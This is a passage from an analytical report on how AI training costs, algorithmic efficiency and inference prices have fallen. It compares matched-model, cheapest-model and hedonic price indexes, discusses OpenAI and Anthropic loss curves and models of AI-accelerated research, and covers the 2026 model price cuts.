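If the largest gains grow with scale, a developer whose training runs stay the same size benefits less than the headline rate suggests. It benefits once, when it switches from an LSTM to a transformer. After that, its measured gain over the LSTM increases only if its training runs get larger.

Gundlach and colleagues note that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the efficiency of a mixture-of-experts transformer relative to an LSTM rises about 63% a year, even without new inventions. This implies that the gain grows about 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in computation. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same sequence of models shows a constant twofold gain, so its annual growth is zero. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the older method used for comparison is also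 known.

At 10¹⁶ operations, the researchers estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over ten years, less than the 32-fold they attribute to hardware. But one H100 at 30% utilisation performs that many operations in about half a minute, and few developers with a product to sell train anything so small. At $3 an hour per H100, $10,000 buys about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, more than a quarter of the 2023 figure. By the same rule, a developer spending $10,000 would get roughly two-thirds of the gain from the transformer that a developer at the 2023 scale would. The disadvantage is much larger against current frontier runs, which use far more computation than the models of 2023.

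Scale also affects who can discover a better method. An idea that helps only in large runs may look useless in a small test, and a developer that can't afford a large test may never find out that it works.

### The same $100 million three years later

The savings from better algorithms and cheaper computation multiply. If the computation needed for a given capability level falls threefold a year and the price of computation falls 1.3-fold a year, the cost of training a model to that level falls 3.9-fold a year. After three years, the cost has fallen 3.9³, or about 59-fold, so a training run that originally cost $100 million would cost about $1.7 million.

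The cost of the largest training runs, by contrast, has risen. If it grows 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI reports, it goes from $100 million to about $4.3 billion in three years. Training the newest model then costs about 2,500 times as much as training a copy of the original $100 million model at that time.

Developers spend 3.5 times as much on training each year. If each dollar also buys 1.3 times as much computation as the year before, the total grows about 4.6-fold a year, close to the 4.1-fold annual growth in the computation used to train notable models. Developers choose to spend what they save on cheaper computation, and a good deal more, on stronger models.

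The cheaper figure depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the rate | Cost of the $100 million run after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded up | $1.7 million |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | $4.9 million |
| 1.09-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, only gains that don't grow with scale | $35 million |

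All three rows are based on the assumption that computation gets 1.3 times cheaper each year, which doesn't happen every year. For instance, chip rental prices rose in 2026.

Training GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, cost about $43,000 for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, according to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In early 2026 he reported that his open-source project nanochat could train a model of the same standard for about $73, in three hours on eight H100 chips. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

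Much of that saving came from better chips. The original run used 5,376 TPU v3 chip-hours and the new one about 24 H100 chip-hours, a 220-fold reduction, but the H100's rated speed is about eight times that of the TPU v3. That leaves about 28-fold for better algorithms and higher utilisation together, or 1.6-fold a year. This is well below threefold, as expected for a small model that was already a transformer in 2019. The $73 covers only the final run, not the work of the many people who found the improvements.

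### OpenAI's loss data

Most evidence on algorithmic efficiency comes from small or open-weight models, because leading companies seldom publish details of their training. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and 0.76 to 47%.

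These figures are for base models, which have only been pretrained to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it skills such as reasoning through a problem.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed pretraining loss data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Their paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

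The ratio is so large partly because the earlier decline was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, mostly through training after pretraining. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the graph may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would make their losses per token hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, because OpenAI had little unseen text to test on.

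In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. When the company solved the problem, it could apply two years of research at once, along with computing capacity it had not yet put into a large pretraining run. The timing is consistent with a statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as the product of two years of research. gw treats this account as the default explanation but does not claim that it is certainly right.

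If gw is right, the rate since February is a poor guide to the future, because a company can use up a backlog only once. The data cover one company and less than a year of faster decline, which is too little to tell whether the cause is a backlog or a lasting change.

Anthropic's data give some support to the backlog account. On December 4, the company's chief science officer published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat, so OpenAI had more catching up to do. The companies used different test data, so their losses can't be compared directly.

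Scores on capability tests don't show the same acceleration. In a December 5 note, which Techkoll describes, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich found no break at that time in two indexes that combine many benchmarks. They suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that gains more from reasoning at length can score higher even if its base model predicts text no better. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

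OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 fit the hypothesis well. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning produced large capability gains with almost no change in loss.

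A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean a lower cost. OpenAI plotted loss against date, so the graph doesn't show how much computation each model used. With *b* at 0.093, a developer can remove 19% of the error above the floor by using ten times as much computation with the same method, or by finding a method that is ten times as efficient. Only the first option makes the training run more expensive, by a factor of ten. Raschka asked for the same graph with computation on the horizontal axis, which would let outsiders start to estimate how much of the fall in loss in 2026 came from greater efficiency.

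### Efficiency when AI does the research

How fast efficiency improves matters even more if AI systems do much of the research. They could find ways to run AI with less compute, so the same chips could run more of these systems, which could then find further savings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the conditions under which this process would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers.

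In the model, AI has to improve in both capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computation produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks without increasing total AI labour. In Tadepalli's central estimate, capability grows fast enough, so efficiency is the likely bottleneck.

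The test for efficiency is a ratio: its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, both as log rates. Progress can keep accelerating only if the ratio is above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency. Tadepalli estimates from staff numbers at leading AI companies that research effort has grown at a log rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing four estimates of efficiency growth by that rate gives very different answers:

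| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Log rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices of open-weight models, net of hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training computation for language models (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training computation for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't grow with scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.1-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 |

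The first row is the closest match for the model's input, because AI researchers would run on finished models. It relies on a small sample over about a year and a half, so Tadepalli pools all four estimates, which gives a log rate of 0.92 and a ratio of 1.07. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations that vary all the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the data are weak and the model ignores the computation needed to run experiments. Progress keeps accelerating in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

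Some efficiency gains grow with scale, so they would be smaller if a fixed number of chips kept training runs from growing. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the correction for this is probably small, and illustrates it with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company had tested its 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

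On a logarithmic scale, that correction lowers the growth rate by about 24%. Whether that is small depends on the starting rate. It would lower Tadepalli's central ratio from 1.07 to about 0.8, too low for progress to keep accelerating. Davidson also mentions rumours that companies see efficiency gains of tenfold a year, which would put the ratio at about 2.7 before the correction and 2.0 after it.

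## How fast prices have fallen

Cheaper computation and better algorithms help buyers only when they lower the price of something buyers want. Published estimates of how fast those prices fall range from 7% a year to a factor of 900 a year. Much of the gap comes from differences in how researchers decide whether two models sold at different dates count as the same product.

### Three methods applied to three models

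A matched-model index compares each model's price with its price a month earlier, averages the changes and links the monthly averages into a series. Comparing each model only with itself holds quality constant.

The cheapest-model method takes a benchmark score and finds the lowest price at which any model reaches that score at each date. This directly measures the price of a fixed level of capability.

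A hedonic index uses every model on sale, whatever its quality. The researcher fits a regression of this form:

log price = constant + *β* × capability + month effect

The price gradient, *β*, is how much more a model costs, on average, for each extra unit of capability. The month effects show how prices change over time at a fixed level of capability. Economists developed the method for products such as computers, which change from year to year.

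Suppose one model is on sale in January and two more arrive during the year:

| Model | Score | Price in January | Price a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $10 | $9.50 |
| B | 70 | not yet on sale | $10 |
| C | 50 | not yet on sale | $1 |

Only A has a price at both dates, so the matched-model index falls by 5%. The lowest price for a score of 50 falls by 90%, from $10 for A to $1 for C. The hedonic regression uses all three models. It uses B to estimate how much extra a score of 70 costs, and the typical price of a score of 50 falls by 69%, from $10 to $3.08, which is the geometric mean of A's new price of $9.50 and C's price of $1.

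A customer whose software works only with A saves 5%, and one who can switch freely saves 90%. The 69% figure covers the whole market, including an old model that few well-informed buyers would still choose.

Waiting another year wouldn't close the gap, because B and C would join the matched-model index only from their second price onward. The index would never include the drop from A's price to C's launch price, which was a tenth of it. Zhu points out that microprocessors once caused the same problem. Posted prices of existing chips stopped changing much and the improvement came through new chips, so the official American price index understated the decline. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses matched models, without a hedonic adjustment, for software in the consumer price index.

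### Early estimates

In November 2024, Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that the cost of a given level of model performance was falling about tenfold a year. The estimate spread widely, though it came from an investor in the industry.

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Adamczewski (2025), working with Ben Cottier and two others at Epoch AI, found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. The team set milestones on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, and tracked the price per token of the models that reached them between April 2023 and March 2025. The price of matching GPT-4's science score fell 40-fold a year.

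The rate at the top of that range can come from a short drop. A price that falls 5.5-fold in three months is falling at a rate of about 900-fold a year, even if it never falls again. Epoch AI noted that the fastest drops had all come in the most recent year and that it was less clear whether they would last.

### The cost of a whole benchmark run

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs to account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME (mock competition mathematics problems) and SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs to fix). The researchers multiplied these counts by the lowest token prices that Artificial Analysis listed at the time, which they found in archived copies of its website.

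The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified the least, with 21 prices for 19 models.

For each benchmark, the researchers fitted this regression:

log(cost of a run) = constant + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × time

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)). It stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain, so a rise from 75% to 90% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 75%. The coefficient *β*₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score.

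This looks like a hedonic regression, but the main results leave out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and cost. What remains is the price-performance frontier, so the rates are closer in spirit to the cheapest-model method. Including every model makes the fall much slower:

| Benchmark | Fall per year, frontier models | 90% interval | Frontier prices | Fall per year, all models |
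|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 | 1.6-fold |

The paper summarizes this as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. The evidence for software engineering is thin. The SWE-bench interval includes multiples below 1, which would mean a rise in cost, so it is consistent with no progress.

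The researchers left out price increases, which makes prices appear to fall slightly faster than they did. Most of these increases happened when a cheap provider stopped offering an old model. They affect customers who depend on that model, but others can switch to a newer one.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the fall. Prices for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold in mathematics. Without the gain from better hardware, the GPQA Diamond fall was about threefold, which the researchers attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better data and distillation. They attribute the faster fall among closed models to competition, which reduces profit margins on those models more than the already thin margins on open-weight models.

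The threefold figure applies only to the best open-weight models. Across all the open-weight models in the GPQA Diamond data, the cost of a given score fell 1.2-fold a year, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4. Hardware improvements alone should have cut the cost by more than that. The researchers suggest that developers often prioritize something other than low cost on these benchmarks, such as speed, so costs for typical models need not fall as fast as for the best ones.

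The rate of decline also varies with the benchmark score. When the researchers grouped GPQA Diamond results into score bands, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that distillation or mixture-of-experts designs may help capable models more. In the 40% to 60% band, prices dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open-weight ones, so the drop looks more like the result of a price war than of a technical advance.

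Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The rate for each benchmark is based on only five to seven record-setting models, so the range is rough, but the cost rose on all three benchmarks.

Some of the progress in benchmark scores therefore came from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, frontier models gained 1.30 logits a year, enough to raise a score from 50% to 79%. With the cost of a run held constant, they gained 0.68, enough to raise it to 66%. The difference was smaller in mathematics, where models gained 2.6 logits a year overall and 2.2 at constant cost. Reinforcement learning may explain this, since it can improve a model's mathematics without directly making each use more expensive.

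Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons their rates are far below the top of Epoch AI's 2025 range: they count the extra tokens that newer models use, their data start a year later and may miss an unusually fast early period, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Their results are closer to those of Erol and colleagues, who estimated in 2025 that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2 a year on another.

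### Prices fall fastest for new capability levels

The 13-fold average that Roodman and Bye report comes from a longer Epoch AI study, which Zhu attributes to Emberson and Roodman. Its five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. The study looks for the cheapest way to reach each score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, so it counts the savings when a newer model reaches an old score with little reasoning.

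Costs fell more slowly for games, at 39% to 43% a quarter (7- to 10-fold a year), than for mathematics, at 50% to 52% a quarter (16- to 19-fold a year). Roodman and Bye add that coarser evidence suggests a similar average rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

How fast the cost of a capability level falls depends more on how long ago a model first reached it than on the subject. When a model first reaches a level, the cost of that level falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slowed steadily between those two points, the cost would fall about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. A researcher who studies only new levels will therefore report a much higher rate than one who studies old levels, even with perfect data.

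Roodman and Bye suggest that the company that first reaches a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. This may also explain the difference between the 31-fold and 1.7-fold rates in *The Price of Progress*, because the highest score band contains the newest levels. A fair test would compare how fast prices fell for high and low levels at the same age. If the price of a 50% score also fell about 30-fold in its first year, age would be enough to explain the difference.

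Costs do not always fall steadily. TechSpot reports that the cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. For more than a year, a buyer who relied on the 13-fold average would have greatly overestimated how far that cost had fallen.

Epoch AI also compares AI with older technologies. Its phrase "18 times faster than lithium batteries" is easy to misread because the figure is a ratio of log rates. Battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, a log rate of 0.14 a year, and the log rate for AI is 2.57, about 18 times as high. The comparisons also cover different periods, and the computing series ends in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973.

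### Prices across the whole market

A hedonic index needs a single measure of quality for all models, but no benchmark covers them all. Zhu builds one from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing. The method estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. Ten anchor benchmarks, each with many scores from both before and after mid-2024, link older models to newer ones.

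The price data cover text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026. Over that period, the matched-model index fell about 7% a year, while the hedonic index fell about 40% a year (log rates of 0.07 and 0.51). The 95% interval for the hedonic decline is 10% to 59% a year (log rates of 0.11 to 0.89).

The regression also shows where the fall came from, because it splits the change into two parts:

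change at constant capability = change in average log price − *β* × change in average capability

The average log price rose by 0.07 a year. The models on sale also became more capable, and at the going price of capability that gain was worth 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted log price therefore fell by 0.51 a year (0.58 − 0.07), entirely because the models improved.

The fall in prices came in jumps, when new models appeared. Half of the total drop came in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini accounted for much of the February drop, and two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, accounted for most of the September drop. Price changes to models already on sale had almost no effect in either month.

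The index fell 56% from January to December 2025, but apparently didn't fall from January to July 2026. Its estimated log change over those later months is +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so a modest fall or rise is possible.

The lowest price for a given level of AI performance fell sharply in 2026. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post by the neuroscience software consultancy CatalystNeuro, tracks the lowest cost per task at fixed levels of an Artificial Analysis index that combines nine tests. One level cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 and 2.2 cents in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. The post estimates a fall of about thirtyfold over a full year, so the 56-fold fall must be unusually fast.

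The consultancy wants a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and report which ones reused data from a public archive. This cost a little over $100 in August, but would have cost several thousand dollars in March at the same level of capability.

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, between those dates. If Luna was the cheapest model at that level in August, the cut accounts for a factor of five, and the fall before it was about 11-fold. Zhu's index would barely change after such a cut, because it had about 295 listings in July, all with roughly equal weight. A fivefold cut to one of them lowers the average log price by about 0.005.

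Equal weights are a limitation because buyers don't spread their spending evenly. Zhu tested the effect of weighting by traffic on 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers. In 2025, the hedonic price of these models fell 7-fold with equal weights and about 21-fold with traffic weights. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that prices fell faster for the models people used most than for the market average.

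The first version of the paper reported a log rate of 0.73 over a period that also included August 2026. Zhu took the August prices from live websites and the earlier ones from archived pages, and almost all the products on the list changed when the source did. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Zhu concluded that the August drop came from the change of source, and the data in the November version end in July.

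### Contaminated benchmarks

Contamination happens when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling memorized answers, so its score overstates how well it can solve new problems. This makes the model seem to offer more capability for its price than it does.

Zhu tested for contamination by checking whether the anchor benchmarks behaved differently for models released in different years. If two models have the same overall capability but the newer one does better on an old benchmark, it may have seen the questions. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test showed such differences. The cause may be contamination or some other difference between models from different years.

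Removing those six anchors left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it slowed the fall in prices. How much depends on how the analyst handles uncertainty about each model's capability:

| Treatment of uncertain capability estimates | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Draw several plausible values for each model | 0.51 (40% a year) | 0.34 (29%) |
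| Correct for expected error | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| Ignore the uncertainty | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) |

Before seeing the results, Zhu chose to draw plausible values. Those draws don't use prices, so they weaken the measured link between price and capability and give the slowest price fall of the three treatments. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right for these data. Without the six anchors, two of the three intervals include zero.

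The rate can change a lot even when the ranking doesn't, because it depends on how much the price rises with each unit of capability. Suppose one model costs $1 and a better one $2.72, a difference of 1 in natural logs. If they are one unit of capability apart, that unit adds 1 to the log price. If a new set of benchmarks puts them two units apart, each unit adds only 0.5, although the better model is still ahead. Similarly, when the suspect anchors were removed and uncertainty was ignored, the estimated gain in capability hardly changed, but the price gradient fell from 1.00 to 0.48, so the same gain added about half as much to the log price.

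The cheapest-model method avoids this problem because it requires only a pass mark, not a scale. But contamination can distort its results in a simpler way. If a cheap model was trained on the test questions, it may reach 75% without the ability that an older, more expensive model needed. The measured price of reaching 75% would then fall without a matching fall in the price of that ability. Checking the result on a new test that no model could have seen would show how much of the fall is real.

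### The price of a completed task

Zhu also tried to build an index of the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The results were inconclusive. One version of the index rose at a log rate of 0.31 a year, another rose at 0.79, and a third fell at 0.48, but each covered a different set of months and all the intervals include zero. The November version of the paper withdraws a per-task result reported in the first version.

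The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number in every earlier month. About two-thirds of the observations rely on that assumption.

Zhu's failure to detect a fall doesn't contradict the 13-fold rate and is only weak evidence against a fall. The per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest at some score in the Epoch AI study, and Zhu states that the data therefore "cannot test" that study's result.

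### The rates in one unit

The table gives every rate as a multiple per year. Zhu's cheapest-model figures use the lowest token price among models above a capability threshold, either the median or the 75th percentile of January 2025. The OECD figure, which Zhu also reports, covers AI services beyond text and code.

| Estimate | Period | Quality measure | Unit priced | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
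| Appenzeller | up to November 2024 | equivalent benchmark performance | token | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2025 study | April 2023 to March 2025 | milestones on six benchmarks | token | 9- to 900-fold |
| OECD | March 2023 to January 2025 | model characteristics | mixed services | 2.4-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | April 2024 to November 2025 | score on one of three benchmarks | benchmark run | 4.7- to 11.7-fold |
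| Gundlach and colleagues, record holders | April 2024 to November 2025 | none: best model at each date | benchmark run | 3- to 18-fold rise |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | scores on five benchmarks | question or puzzle | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | year to August 2026 | level on a nine-test index | task | about 30-fold |
| Zhu, matched models | January 2025 to July 2026 | same model | token | 1.07-fold |
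| Zhu, hedonic | January 2025 to July 2026 | scale built from 64 benchmarks | token | 1.7-fold (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Zhu, cheapest model | January 2025 to July 2026 | above a set point on the same scale | token | 1.6- to 2.3-fold |

The range after Zhu's hedonic rate covers the three treatments of uncertainty, with and without the suspect anchors. Another hedonic study, by Zhang, Zhang and Xu, estimates that prices fell 71% a year, or 3.4-fold.

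The matched-model rate is consistent with the other rates. Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model, but the price of a given capability can still fall quickly if new models undercut old ones. The rising cost of record-setting models is also consistent with all these rates, because each one scores higher than the last.

Much of the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold also arises because Zhu measures token prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye measure the lowest cost of reaching a given score. A new model may cost nearly as much per token as an old one but need far fewer tokens for the same task. In the GPQA Diamond example, if the starting model was o3-mini, the output price per token fell less than fourfold while the number of tokens per question fell about 200-fold.

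The two studies with the most similar questions broadly agree. Roodman and Bye report a 16- to 19-fold rate in mathematics, which lies within the interval for the mathematics problems in *The Price of Progress*. Their central rate is slightly faster, as one would expect, because their method also searches for the cheapest reasoning setting.

Zhu's cheapest-model rate is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's 2025 study. Both track the lowest price per token at a constant capability, but Zhu finds that it falls about 2-fold a year, while Epoch AI found at least 9-fold. The periods overlap by only three months, so the fall in token prices may have slowed sharply in 2025. Errors in measuring capability may also explain the difference. Zhu's sample has only 14 models above the lower capability cut-off in January 2025 and 7 above the higher one, and plausible errors in their capability scores could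 put the rate at the higher cut-off anywhere from 1.2-fold to 4.3-fold a year.

Researchers also disagree about how much more capable one model is than another. This explains why Zhu's own results range from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold on the same prices. More price data wouldn't narrow that range, though better tests might.

The evidence for 2026 is unsettled. The typical token price at constant capability was roughly flat through July, while the cheapest cost per task dropped steeply by August. Both can be true if a few models became much cheaper than the rest, or if new models needed far fewer tokens per task. Zhu recommends measuring token counts every month, which would help distinguish these explanations.

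## Why savings reach buyers

A provider that finds a cheaper way to run a model can lower its price, keep the saving as profit, or spend it on research. Suppose a company sells a million tokens for $2 and its serving cost falls from $1 to 80 cents. If it keeps the price at $2, its profit per million tokens rises from $1 to $1.20. If it cuts the price by 10%, to $1.80, that profit returns to $1, so the cut is more profitable than keeping the old price only if it raises sales by more than 20%.

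Whether sales rise that much depends on how easily customers can move between sellers. Economists have a standard rule for the most profitable price:

(price − serving cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ price sensitivity

The left side is the gross margin. Price sensitivity is the percentage of sales a seller loses when it raises its price by 1%. The most profitable margin is 50% at a sensitivity of 2 and 10% at a sensitivity of 10.

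Customers care more about price when rival models are about as good and easy to switch to. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) points out that a programmer can often try a different model by changing one setting. Competition between hosts also keeps the price of open-weight models close to the cost of running them, which limits what a developer can charge for a closed model of similar quality.

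### Savings that arrive with new models

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied this competition on the OpenRouter marketplace in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They used archived copies of the site to reconstruct weekly prices and sales for 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026. Over that period, weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion.

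Their hedonic index gives more weight to models that process more tokens. It holds constant each model's capability, speed and context window (the amount of text it can handle at once), whether it is a reasoning model, and whether its weights are open. By this measure, prices fell 71% a year.

With the same weighting by tokens, the prices of models already on sale instead rose about 11% a year, because Google and DeepSeek each raised the promotional launch price of a popular model after customers had adopted it. With equal weights, prices fell 14% a year. Developers of closed models changed a given list price in only 4.8% of months, or about once every 21 months.

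Zhang and colleagues conclude that prices at constant quality fall because new models enter the market, and that price cuts on existing models contribute very little. Old models tend to lose customers while their prices stay the same. The researchers tracked 62 frontier versions, defined as those in the most capable tenth of the market at launch. Starting from its fourth week on sale, the median version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty, and had about 4% of its original share left after a year. Newer models from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share.

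A version can lose share without losing much revenue. The marketplace's total revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than it had at four weeks.

Buyers' preferences help explain why developers compete by releasing new models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation of extra capability, roughly a year of progress at the frontier, multiplies a model's share of traffic by about 15. By their main estimate, halving the model's price multiplies its share by only about 1.6. Other methods in the paper put the effect of halving the price as high as about fourfold, which is still far smaller than the effect of capability. The researchers had no price experiment that could settle which estimate is right.

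These results describe buyers who chose OpenRouter, a marketplace built for switching between models. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the developers' own consumer apps. In programming, which makes up half the classified traffic, a frontier model loses half its share in nine weeks. The same loss takes seven months in role-play, and the researchers found no decline in translation during the first year. A hospital that has spent months testing one model will probably switch more slowly than a programmer on OpenRouter.

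### The price cuts of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers cut the prices of existing models. The table shows price changes from Woolf's timeline, along with the cut to GPT-5.6 Terra that OpenAI announced on July 30. Fable and Opus are Anthropic models, and prices are per million input and output tokens.

| Date | Model | How buyers got the lower price | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | cut to an existing model | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
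| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | cut to an existing model | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | three-month cut to an existing model | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | new version | $10 / $50, stored input $1 | $10 / $50, stored input $0.25 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | new version | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | new version | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
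| September 22 | Opus 5.5 | new version | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |

The Luna price cut was a clear exception to the pattern on OpenRouter. How much it mattered relative to Luna's release depends on the comparison. On BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for obscure facts, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% at a total cost of $33.27. Luna scored 84.0% for $1.33 at its launch price, a 25-fold saving. The price cut would reduce that to about 27 cents, a further fivefold saving.

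In token prices, by contrast, most of the total fall came from the price cut. According to a comparison in Tom's Hardware, Luna's index score matches that of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 for input and $15 for output, so Luna was only 2.5 times cheaper per token when it launched.

Epoch AI's 725-fold example probably also uses the lower price, because $0.0004 per question would buy very little output at the launch price. Without the price cut, the cost per question would have fallen about 145-fold, or 28-fold a year instead of 80-fold.

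| Comparison with Luna | Fall at launch price | Fall after the cut | Cut's share of the fall, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, cost of a BrowseComp run | 25-fold | 125-fold | 33% |
| GPT-5.4, price per token | 2.5-fold | 12.5-fold | 64% |
| Early-2025 model, cost per GPQA Diamond question | 145-fold | 725-fold | 24% |

So new models still explain most of the fall in the cost of completing a task, although the price cut for this model was too large to ignore. The distinction between a new model and a price cut also depends partly on naming. If OpenAI had waited and sold the same Luna under a new name at 20 cents, Zhang and colleagues would have counted it as a new entrant. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that OpenAI credited the September prices to improvements in inference and caching, much as it had credited the July cuts to efficiency.

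### Why OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%

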